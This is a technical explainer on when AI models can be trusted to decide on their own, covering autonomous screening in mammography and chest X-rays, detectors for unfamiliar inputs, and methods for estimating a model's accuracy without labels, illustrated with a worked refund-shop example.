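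The researchers applied the rule to 41,469 Dutch mammograms from 2003 to 2018, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. They came from 15,522 women and included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 *interval cancers*, which appear between screenings. Radiologists would have read only 61.9% of the mammograms, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). The system would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 screenings, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and both would have recalled about 24 women per 1,000. The difference in detection is about one cancer per 10,000 screenings, though rounding makes that figure uncertain.

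The study used old mammograms, so the model's decisions did not affect any patient's care. In RSNA's *AI improves mammogram interpretation*, Verboom said "We're not there yet" about letting AI clear women without a radiologist, and called for a prospective trial to measure the time saved. The saving could be less than 38%, because the mammograms left for radiologists may take longer to read. Verboom also told AJMC (2025) that the numbers probably don't transfer directly to countries such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. There, the model would replace one reading instead of two, so *c* would be smaller and *r* could be larger.

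An earlier Norwegian study shows how missed cancers increase as an AI system decides more cases. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* used an AI system to score 122,969 past screenings from 1 to 10 for suspicion of cancer. Two radiologists had found cancer in 0.61% of screenings. If the AI system had cleared scores of 1 to 5 on its own, radiologists would have had half as many mammograms to read, and detection would have been 0.60%. If it had cleared every score below 10, detection would have fallen to 0.53%. Of the cancers the radiologists found, the first policy would have missed about one per 10,000 screenings, and the second about eight.

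Some of those losses might be recovered, because the AI system gave high scores to some women who later developed interval cancers. If radiologists had acted on those scores, detection could have reached 0.63% under the first policy and 0.56% under the second.

### Chest X-rays reported as normal

For chest X-rays, researchers have mainly studied handing the normal images over to a model. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, a study at several centres, found that a model could identify half of the normal images while remaining very sensitive to urgent and critical findings. Only 29% of the images were normal, so this would reduce radiologists' reporting work by about 15%. The reduction depends on the share of images that are normal as well as on the model's ability. If the same model recognised half of the normal images in a clinic where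 47% were normal, it could report about 23% of all images.

The ordinary error rate is a poor guide in this setting. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that published estimates of the share of chest X-rays showing disease range from 1% to 20%. At 1%, a model that called every image normal would have an error rate of 1%, so it would meet a 2% limit on selective risk at full coverage while missing every patient with disease. A hospital therefore needs a separate limit on missed disease, with the most urgent conditions counted on their own.

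Passing an image on also means waiting for a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* argues for autonomy in the United Kingdom, which has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and an estimated 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. Delay raises *c* in Chow's rule, so a hospital with a long backlog can justify a higher error rate than one where a radiologist reads each image the same day. The proposal would let the treating clinician ask a radiologist to review any X-ray. This could catch an error when the patient's symptoms contradict a normal report, but it protects patients who have no symptoms yet less well.

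## Detecting inputs unlike those the model was tested on

The guarantees for audits and confidence thresholds hold only if future cases resemble the labelled ones. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* is unlike the inputs a model was trained or tested on. Researchers have built many detectors that try to recognise such inputs one at a time, so that a person can take over before the model's judgment takes effect.

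### Three ways a claim can be unfamiliar

Suppose the refund shop audits its model on clothing and ceramics, then starts selling electric scooters. A claim about a dead scooter battery is a new kind of claim, which researchers call novelty or *semantic shift*. A claim about a cracked vase photographed at night under a yellow lamp is a familiar kind in a new form, which they call *covariate shift*. Now suppose the shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30. The right answer to a claim made on day 45 changes from approve to refuse, but the claim looks exactly like claims in the audit, so no detector that examines only the claim can detect the change.

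Most research on detecting unfamiliar inputs concerns new kinds of things. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, notes that some researchers also want to reject familiar things in new forms, because these often lower accuracy. The boundary between familiar and new forms is hard to draw. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues brightened photographs in steps. A classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, and any of those steps could serve as the boundary.

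### Scores based on confidence and distance

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. The detector's AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one.

The simplest score is the model's own confidence. For each possible answer *c*, a classifier computes a number called a *logit*, *f*_c(*x*), and converts the logits into probabilities:

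*p*_c(*x*) = e^(*f*_c(*x*)) / Σ_k e^(*f*_k(*x*)).

The *maximum softmax probability* is the highest probability the model assigns to any answer, and a low value suggests that the input is unfamiliar. The *energy score*, log Σ_k e^(*f*_k(*x*)), also reflects the overall size of the logits, which is lost when they are converted to probabilities. If the logits for "approve" and "refuse" are 10 and 6 for one claim and 4 and 0 for another, the maximum softmax probability is 98.2% for both, because it depends only on the difference between the two logits. Their energy scores are 10.02 and 4.02. If familiar claims usually score about 10, the second claim's score suggests that it is unfamiliar.

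Other detectors measure distance. Let *z*(*x*) be the *features* of an input, the numbers inside the network just before its final layer. The *Mahalanobis distance* is

*D*(*x*) = min_c (*z*(*x*) − *μ*_c)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z*(*x*) − *μ*_c),

where *μ*_c is the average of the features for class *c* and *Σ* is their covariance, which records how much they vary. A departure counts for more in a direction where familiar inputs hardly vary. Five units add 25 to the distance where the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 where it is 10.

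This weighting can cause a detector to miss conspicuous changes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detectors, partly on photographs of skin lesions that included ink marks. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. The researchers suggest that changes in colour lie mostly along directions in which the features already vary a lot, so the distance gives these changes little weight.

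### Why house numbers can seem more familiar than horses

A generative model seems to offer a more direct score. It learns the probability density *p*(*x*) of familiar inputs, so a detector could flag any input with a low density, or *likelihood*. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail completely, with unfamiliar inputs receiving a higher likelihood than familiar ones. They trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New photographs from the same collection scored 3.46 bits, while photographs of house numbers, a kind of image absent from its training data, scored only 2.39. Two other types of generative model failed in the same way.

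The house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, so they fall near the middle of the familiar range, where the density is high. Nalisnick and colleagues could raise an image's likelihood by making it greyer, and images of a single colour had the highest likelihood.

A biased coin shows why high likelihood can be suspicious. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. But anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a different coin, because almost all sequences from the 60% coin contain close to 60 heads. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) uses this idea to test whether likelihoods are typical of the training data, so unusually high values count against an input too. The test caught several of the difficult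 cases.

A deeper objection comes from Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. By Bayes' rule, suspicion should rise with the ratio

*p*(*x* given unfamiliar) / *p*(*x* given familiar),

and a model of familiar inputs supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values flags numbers far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.86. Simply flagging larger numbers gives 0.92, but nobody could know to do that from the familiar values alone.

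### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong judgments

The shop wants to catch wrong judgments, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs may be poor at that. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured how well detectors caught both unfamiliar inputs and wrong judgments, using 56 image classifiers that had the same design but were trained differently. The table gives AUROCs for three of the 21 detectors they tested. GRAM uses statistics from many layers of the network, and the nearest-neighbour detector measures an input's distance to the closest training examples.

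| Detector | Unfamiliar images against familiar ones judged correctly | Unfamiliar images against familiar ones judged wrongly | Wrong judgments against right ones, familiar images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |

GRAM is good at recognising unfamiliar images but no better than chance at recognising errors on familiar ones. Krumpl and colleagues count this as a strength, because it suggests that the score reflects a real change in the inputs. At the shop, GRAM would let errors on ordinary claims through. Softmax confidence is better than GRAM at recognising errors on familiar images but worse at recognising unfamiliar ones. It often confuses unfamiliar images with familiar ones that the classifier got wrong, but this is harmless if both should go to a reviewer.

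Li and colleagues argue that small changes can't repair such detectors, because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training hadn't required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. Confidence fails for a different reason. It can be low for a familiar photograph that contains several objects, and high for an unfamiliar one that happens to match a single class well.

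They found the same problem in language. BART, an early language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was also confident on text from two other collections. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples, confidence-based detectors accepted over 90% of the unfamiliar ones. One of those collections, SNLI, poses the same task with the same three possible answers, so BART may have judged many of its examples correctly, in which case flagging them would have wasted reviewers' time.

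Detectors can even respond to image properties unrelated to what the model has learned. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested detectors on networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing that could distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones, so the AUROC should be about 0.5. Some detectors still separated certain corrupted images from normal ones.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) scored detectors on how well they identified classifiers' errors. The table shows results for classifiers of CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Each figure is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

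| What changed | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New varieties of known things | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Using distance helped with two of the three sets of new classes and did worse everywhere else. Across all their datasets, Jaeger and colleagues found no published method that beat softmax confidence over a realistic range of changes.

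Some defenders of OOD detection have responded by changing what counts as OOD. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes a proposal by Averly and Chao to define OOD inputs separately for each model, according to whether the model judges them correctly. The OOD inputs are then the ones the model gets wrong, but a detector has to compete with ordinary confidence scores at predicting those errors. Other defenders still define OOD inputs by their novelty but focus on kinds of novelty that matter in practice. Anthony and colleagues, for example, counted images with ink marks as OOD because the marks lower the classifier's accuracy and hospital records don't show which images have them.

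The case for detecting novel inputs is strongest when the model can't possibly be right about them. A classifier of cats and dogs is certain to mislabel a frog, as Guérin and colleagues point out, and it may do so confidently. The refund model can still be right about a scooter claim, because the correct answer is still either "approve" or "refuse". It may judge scooter claims well, but finding out requires testing it on labelled ones.

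### What a detector can learn from familiar data alone

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues studied whether any algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs without seeing examples of them. They call detection *learnable* if an algorithm's expected loss approaches the lowest possible for its type of model as it gets more familiar data, whatever OOD inputs later arrive. They proved that detection is not learnable if OOD inputs can come from any distribution at all.

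The main obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose claims above $500 make up 1% of familiar claims and half of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of 10,000 future claims are unfamiliar, 99 of the large claims will be familiar and 50 unfamiliar, so the best policy is to accept all large claims as familiar. If 10% are unfamiliar, 90 of the large claims will be familiar and 500 unfamiliar, so the best policy is to flag them all. The familiar data are the same in both cases, so we can't determine which policy is right by collecting more of them.

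Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues proved that, without overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, a large enough sample would include nearly every familiar input, and the detector could flag everything else. This is of little help to the shop, where almost every claim is unique.

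The theorems allow detection to succeed in narrower settings. With a limited set of familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a single rule can be close to the best possible on both the familiar inputs and every kind of unfamiliar input that might appear with them. This condition can hold when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

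In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider such results too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several negative results become positive under *non-uniform* learnability, which lets the amount of data needed vary between problems. But a deployer doesn't know which problem it faces, so it can't tell from the theorem when it has enough data.

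### Ten thousand refund requests

Suppose 200 of 10,000 refund requests are novel. A detector that catches 90% of novel requests and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary ones will flag 180 novel requests and 980 ordinary ones, so only about one in six flagged requests is novel.

Suppose also that the model errs on 1.5% of ordinary claims, and that these errors are unrelated to the flag, as they nearly were for GRAM. The ordinary claims then contain 147 errors, and the detector misses about 132 of them. If the model errs on a quarter of novel claims, it makes 50 errors there, and the detector catches 45. The error rate among unflagged claims is about 1.55%, compared with 1.97% among all claims.

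The detector still saves money at the shop's earlier prices, $200 for an error and $6 for each claim passed to a reviewer. Reviewing a novel claim saves $44 on average, because the model's errors would have cost $50. Reviewing an ordinary claim loses $3. The net saving is about $5,000, but if novel claims made up less than about 0.75% of requests, the false alarms would cost more than the detector saved.

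### Recent benchmarks

A detector this good may be hard to find. Benchmarks pair familiar images with unfamiliar ones, which researchers call *near* or *far* depending on how closely they resemble the familiar images. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Unfamiliar images missed when 5% of familiar ones are flagged |
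|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO (near) | 0.842 | 60.9% |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 0.967 | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 0.842 | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits (far) | 0.9997 | 0.01% |

Novel refund claims will usually be near cases, because a scooter claim has the same form as any other. If the shop's detector performed at the rates for NINCO, it would flag 78 of the 200 novel claims and 490 ordinary ones, and the saving would fall to about $2,000.

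A deployer also can't simply pick the top-ranked detector. Krumpl and colleagues found that the kind of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC and the pairing of detector with training method another 21%, far more than either the detector or the training method alone. A more accurate classifier doesn't guarantee better detection either. Average detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard classifier, and then declined slightly.

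Tests of these detectors can contain mistakes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, suggests withholding a class from training and using it as the unfamiliar data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) shows the effect of forgetting to withhold it. A detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, far worse than chance. But the classifier had trained on memos, and the detector's examples of familiar documents also included them, so it was correct to score them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier, the AUROC was 0.911. A check of 24 standard benchmark pairs flagged one, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the similarity of the two collections.

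### When nobody outside the developer knows the training data

A shop that rents a language model can't check whether a claim resembles the model's training data, because the shop has never seen that data. Researchers have the same problem. Anthony and colleagues left CLIP and similar models out of their study because the training data probably included the test images or others like them. This also casts doubt on the CLIP results above, since CLIP may have been trained on some of the images treated as unfamiliar, or on similar ones.

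The shop knows which claims it audited, so it can define "unfamiliar" as unlike those claims. A second model can convert each claim into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the shop can measure how far a new claim lies from the nearest audited ones. The shop doesn't need access to the deployed model's internals to do this.

A flag from such a detector means only that the input is unlike those in the audit. The language model may have read thousands of complaints about scooter batteries in training and may judge them well. But the audit contained none, so its bound on the error rate doesn't cover them.

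### Combining novelty with uncertainty

Because confidence and novelty scores miss different errors, a deployer might use both. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes a method called PAGER that combines a model's uncertainty with a measure of how poorly an input fits the training data. In tests on models that predict numbers, it identified failures better than leading methods based on uncertainty alone. Li and colleagues found less benefit from combining scores to detect unfamiliar inputs. Adding a softmax score to a Mahalanobis score helped some classifiers recognise unusual textures but had no clear advantage on two other collections.

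The shop could keep the two scores separate and review any claim that either one flags. After the novelty detector flags 1,160 claims, 8,840 remain, with about 137 errors. If the least confident tenth of those 8,840 claims contains half the errors, reviewing that tenth saves about another $8,400, more than the novelty detector saved.

Guérin and colleagues found that a detector also improves if its examples of familiar inputs exclude those the model misjudged. For the shop, this would mean measuring distance only to audited claims the model got right.

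### Comparing two environments before deployment

Before it grants autonomy, the shop can collect a batch of claims from the new environment and compare them with the audited ones. This is easier than judging whether a single claim is unfamiliar, because the shop has examples of both kinds, which the detectors in this section lack. Li and colleagues found that a simple classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images beat the best detector they tried. Balachandran found the same in 19 settings, where classifiers trained on both reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00 and no detector matched them.

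The shop could take 1,000 claims from each environment, train a classifier on half of them to tell which environment a claim came from, and use it to score the other half. It would then swap the halves and repeat, so that every claim gets a score. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier found little overall difference between the environments. A high AUROC may be due to something harmless, such as the date or a redesigned form, so the shop should remove those details before training.

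A small group of novel claims barely affects the AUROC. If scooters account for 20 of the 1,000 new claims, a classifier that identifies all 20 but can't tell the other new claims from the old ones has an AUROC of only 0.51, which could easily arise by chance. Employees should therefore read the claims that the classifier rates as most clearly new, because the scooter claims would rank at the top.

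The classifier's output also shows how the mix has changed. With equal samples, if it gives a claim a probability *g* of coming from the new environment, then *g*/(1 − *g*) estimates how much more common such claims are there. If *g* is 80%, the estimate is four times as common. These ratios are the importance weights that Ulichney and Coston used, and they can help estimate how much the shift will reduce accuracy. They can't be used for scooters, because the audit has no scooter claims to reweight. The shop would have to send those claims to a reviewer until it had labelled at least 99, the minimum for its 3% limit.

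The comparison would also miss the shorter return period, because the claims look the same in both environments. To find such errors, employees would have to relabel some of the audited claims under the current rules.

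## Estimating accuracy when no labels are available

A shop that moves its model to a new stream of claims will have thousands of unlabelled claims within days, but labelling them takes time and money. *Label-free accuracy estimation* means estimating a model's accuracy on new cases whose right answers are unknown. Most methods start from an audit in an old environment, then use the model's behaviour on the new cases to estimate how much its accuracy has changed. Some do well on standard tests, but no method can work in every environment.

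### Two shops with identical claims

Suppose two shops receive the same 1,000 claims a day, with identical wording and photographs. One accepts returns for 60 days and the other for 30. The model is not given either rule and approves 120 claims made between day 31 and day 60. Those approvals are correct at the 60-day shop but wrong at the 30-day shop. If the model makes 20 other errors at each shop, its accuracy is 98% at the 60-day shop and 86% at the 30-day shop.

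The inputs, judgments and confidence scores are the same at both shops, so any method that uses only these must return the same estimate for both. The best compromise, 92%, is six points off at each shop, and more unlabelled claims wouldn't improve it. The shops could write their return periods into the model's instructions, but many rules are unwritten, such as how deep a scratch must be to count as damage. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats such facts as omitted variables. It sets a plausible range for their influence and calculates the worst performance within that range.

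Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of the argument. Even if someone knows everything about the old environment, including the right answers, and everything about the new inputs, they can determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on those inputs only if a further assumption settles how the right answers depend on them.

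Two common assumptions can fit the same unlabelled data but give very different estimates of a model's error rate. Suppose a model approves every claim, so its error rate is the share of claims that are fraudulent. In an audit of 100 claims, 18 of the 90 honest claims and 8 of the 10 fraudulent ones included a close-up photograph. In the new environment, half of all claims include one. One assumption is that claims with and without close-ups are each as likely to be fraudulent as before. In that case, 8 in 26 of the claims with close-ups are fraudulent, as are 2 in 74 of the others, and the error rate is about 17%. The other assumption, *label shift*, is that honest and fraudulent customers each include close-ups as often as before, and only the share of fraudulent claims has changed. In that case, half of all claims must be fraudulent to account for the increase in close-ups, so the error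 rate is 50%.

Every method therefore adds an assumption. The table also lists what each one requires, because a shop that rents its model often lacks it.

| Method | Assumption about the new environment | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting audited cases | The same evidence still implies the same right answer | Old labels and both sets of inputs |
| Average confidence | Confidence matches accuracy | The model's probabilities |
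| Difference of confidences | The model is as overconfident as before | The same, plus old labels |
| Average thresholded confidence | The share of judgments below a fixed confidence still equals the error rate | The same, plus old labels |
| Disagreement | Two models disagree as often as one of them errs | Several separately trained models |
| Representation consistency | Models get a case right when they represent it alike | The internals of several models |

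According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most research on these methods relies on strong assumptions about where a change comes from. In practice, customers and data quality may change together.

### Average confidence and thresholds

Suppose the shop has ten audited claims, eight of which the model got right, and ten new unlabeled claims. A real estimate would need far more claims, but ten are enough to show the arithmetic.

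| Claims | The model's confidence in each judgment (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Audited | 99, 98, 97, 95, 93, 90, 86, 81, 72, 60 | 87.1% |
| New | 98, 96, 94, 91, 88, 79, 74, 70, 65, 55 | 81.0% |

*Average confidence* uses the 81% as its estimate of accuracy. But on the audited claims, the model's average confidence was 87.1% and its accuracy was only 80%. *Difference of confidences* corrects for this by subtracting the fall in confidence from the accuracy on the audited claims, which gives 80 − (87.1 − 81.0), or 73.9%. *Temperature scaling*, another correction, divides the model's logits by a number chosen to make confidence match accuracy on the audited claims.

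*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), the method Garg and colleagues propose, finds a threshold *t* such that

share of old cases with confidence below *t* = error rate on old cases,

and then estimates the new error rate as the share of new cases below *t*. The model got two of the ten audited claims wrong, so two should fall below the threshold, and 75% will do. Four of the new claims fall below 75%, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. The two audited errors need not be the two least confident judgments, because only the counts have to match.

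The three methods give estimates of 81%, 74% and 60%, and without labels the shop can't tell which is closest. Garg and colleagues compared the methods on many labeled datasets. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. The last two rows both use animal categories from training, but one has the same kinds of animal within each category and the other has new kinds.

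| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement of two models | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet photographs | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Animals, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row, but its error nearly tripled when the kinds of animal were new. A shop that starts selling scooters would be in a similar position. The results on reviews and comments come from an early language test that used DistilBERT, a small model that is now very old. Even ATC's 1.6-point error on reviews is more than half of the refund shop's 3% limit.

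Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple artificial task with one reliable cue and one misleading cue. ATC's accuracy estimate stays exact if the misleading cue becomes more or less common, but it is too high if the strongest examples of the reliable cue disappear.

### MOVAL

A single threshold can fit badly when a model is better at some answers than at others. Most of the shop's claims deserve approval, so a threshold fitted to all audited claims mostly reflects approvals. It would work poorly if a rise in fraud made refusals common.

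Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, present MOVAL, a tool that estimates a model's accuracy without labels. It fits a separate threshold or other correction for each answer the model can give, then averages several estimates based on different confidence scores. They tested it in 6,572 settings across six image tasks. For classification, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.09 points, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method.

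Of the 197 shifts in the classification tests, 190 were artificial corruptions of small photographs. For the other seven, which were real, Li and colleagues trained a model on one collection of skin lesions and applied it to seven collections from other institutions. MOVAL cut the estimation error on these seven by 43%, from 6.9 points to 3.9. Estimates of other measures were much worse. For *sensitivity*, the share of real cases that a model catches, the average estimation error in the classification tests was 15.8 points. At the shop, sensitivity would be the share of fraud that the model catches.

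The worst results came from brain scans, on which the model had to outline stroke damage. Li and colleagues estimated its F1 score, which combines missed damage and false detections into a score out of 100. MOVAL's estimates were off by an average of 2.1 points on artificially altered scans and 25.5 points on scans from 12 unfamiliar scanners. They built MOVAL for shifts like a change of scanner, although the patients may have differed too. A simpler method they tested was off by 16.8 points on the same scans, but nobody could have known to choose it without labels.

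Li and colleagues accept that the problem is "not identifiable in general" and present MOVAL as an aid to monitoring. They recommend manual review or more labels when the estimate falls below what the application requires, or when the confidence scores give conflicting estimates.

### Testing for a drop beyond a margin

A shop may not need an exact figure if it can establish that accuracy hasn't fallen much. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, turn this into a statistical test. They train a small model on labelled cases to predict, from signals such as confidence, whether each judgment is right. They then average its predictions over the old and new cases, giving *μ*_old and *μ*_new, and test whether

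*μ*_new ≥ *μ*_old − *m*,

where *m* is the largest acceptable drop. The test starts from the assumption that the drop is too large. If the evidence doesn't overturn this, the result is "inconclusive", so a small sample can't clear a model by default.

Suppose the estimated accuracy is 98.0% on audited claims and 97.6% on new ones, and the standard error of the difference is 0.25 points. At 95% confidence, the drop is at most 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.25, or about 0.8 points. The model passes if the largest allowed drop is one point.

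Pouget and colleagues ran about 29,000 tests on satellite images, online comments and images from genetic experiments. On the satellite images, the filter detected every drop in accuracy of more than three points. But the guarantee covers only the sampling error in the two averages. If the small model overestimates accuracy on the new cases, the filter can pass a model that has become much worse, and it would pass the refund model at both the 60-day and the 30-day shop. Pouget and colleagues suggest tightening the margin to allow for this. A shop that fears an overestimate of half a point would reduce its margin to half a point, and the model in the example would then fail. Measuring the overestimate requires labels from the new environment.

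### Learning from other models' failures

The methods described so far must be refitted for each new model. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) train one evaluator on data from many reference models. For each reference model, they measure how several sets of cases differ from its training data, and pair these measurements with its true accuracy on each set. The evaluator learns how accuracy tends to fall as the differences grow, and uses a short list of numbers to represent what is particular to each model. To assess a new model, the researchers adjust only that list, using a small set of labelled cases if one is available.

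The method has been applied to image classification and to Text2SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a database query. Labeling Text2SQL examples for a company's own database may take experts weeks. The method assumes that a new model's accuracy falls in the same pattern as the reference models' did. It also requires measurements on the new model's training data, which rules out most commercial language models.

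### Disagreement between separately trained models

Suppose a shop trains many copies of a model from different random starting points. In a group of 100 similar claims, 90 deserve approval, and each copy approves 90% more or less at random. Each copy is then wrong on 18% of the claims (0.9 × 0.1 from approving bad claims plus 0.1 × 0.9 from refusing good ones). Two copies also disagree on 18% (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so the shop could learn the error rate by counting disagreements.

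The rate at which two copies of a model disagree is a good estimate of their error rate only if the share of copies that favour an answer matches the share of claims for which it is right. If 90% of copies approve each of 100 claims but only 70 of the claims deserve approval, two copies disagree on an average of 18% of the claims, while each copy is wrong on an average of 34%. Shared mistakes probably explain the 17.9-point estimation error on Amazon reviews, where both models started from the same pretrained DistilBERT.

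A variant called *agreement-on-the-line* allows for some shared mistakes. When researchers plot many models' accuracy in a new environment against their accuracy in the old one, the points often fall on a line. The agreement between pairs of models often falls on the same line:

*Φ*⁻¹(new accuracy) = *a* × *Φ*⁻¹(old accuracy) + *b*,
*Φ*⁻¹(new agreement) = *a* × *Φ*⁻¹(old agreement) + *b*.

Here *Φ*⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, which makes the line straighter. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a user can fit *a* and *b* to agreement and apply them to accuracy. If *a* is 1 and *b* is −0.44, a pair of models that agreed on 90% of old claims agrees on 80% of new ones. A model with 98% accuracy on old claims would have about 94.7% accuracy on new ones.

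*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this on versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama fine-tuned to answer questions about Wikipedia articles. The test questions were about other texts. On Reddit posts, the estimates differed from the true score by 3.6% of its value, compared with 26.6% for plain agreement and 19.1% for ATC. ATC was slightly more accurate on new Wikipedia articles.

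The method depends heavily on how the models differ. When all the models were copies of a single pretrained model, agreement matched accuracy well only if each copy began with a different random final layer. Shuffling the training data or using different parts of it left the copies too similar. The comparison also excluded shifts where agreement didn't fall close to a line. A user can check for this without labels, but passing the check doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. The method was unreliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning, which is how most companies use language models today.

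### Consistency of representations

Some models output a list of numbers representing the input, not an answer, so there are no judgments to compare. The lists can't be compared directly either, because each model arranges its inputs differently. MIT News' *How to assess a general-purpose AI model’s reliability before it’s deployed* describes how researchers instead choose a set of reference inputs and find which of them lie closest to the new input in each model. If these neighbours are much the same across models, the researchers treat the representation as reliable.

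For example, a cracked vase might lie near other cracked pottery in one model and near intact lampshades in another. The shop would then have reason to doubt both models' representations of the claim. *Great Models Think Alike* (2023) scores how similarly two models rank an input's neighbours and averages the score over several outside models. Higher scores were associated with higher accuracy on ImageNet.

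Training an ensemble of large models for this purpose is expensive. Even with existing models, a user has to run several of them and keep a reference set. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) therefore trains a small network to predict the models' agreement from one model's representation. The user would then not have to run the extra models, but would still need access to the one model's internals.

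Another internal signal is how widely a language model's representations spread out. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) found that the spread was greater for groups of questions that Llama models answered more accurately. In one test, the average spread in an eight-billion-parameter model was 0.089 when all the answers were right and 0.076 when 30% were right. In a one-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.194 and 0.190, a difference barely larger than the sampling error.

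### Language models behind an API

Most deployers reach a language model through an API, which accepts inputs and returns outputs. Many of these models don't return probabilities, as Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pinocchio*. Without probabilities, deployers can't use the confidence methods, MOVAL or the Suitability Filter in their usual form. They also can't inspect the model's representations or retrain it to create separate copies.

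A deployer without labels can still run the model repeatedly and measure how often its answers agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with 265,000 answers from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer in 89% of runs on average, but that answer was right only 48% of the time. When at least 80% of the runs agreed, it was still wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often (82%) but was right slightly more often (52%), so ranking the two by self-agreement would have favored the less accurate model. These models date from 2025, but a smaller check on newer Claude models found the same overconfidence.

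Different companies' models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often agreed on questions both got wrong, especially when both were accurate overall. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The problem may be growing, since *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measured agreement between pairs of models at 0.056 for 2024 models and 0.178 for 2026 models. Counting disagreements between leading models is therefore likely to underestimate their error rates.

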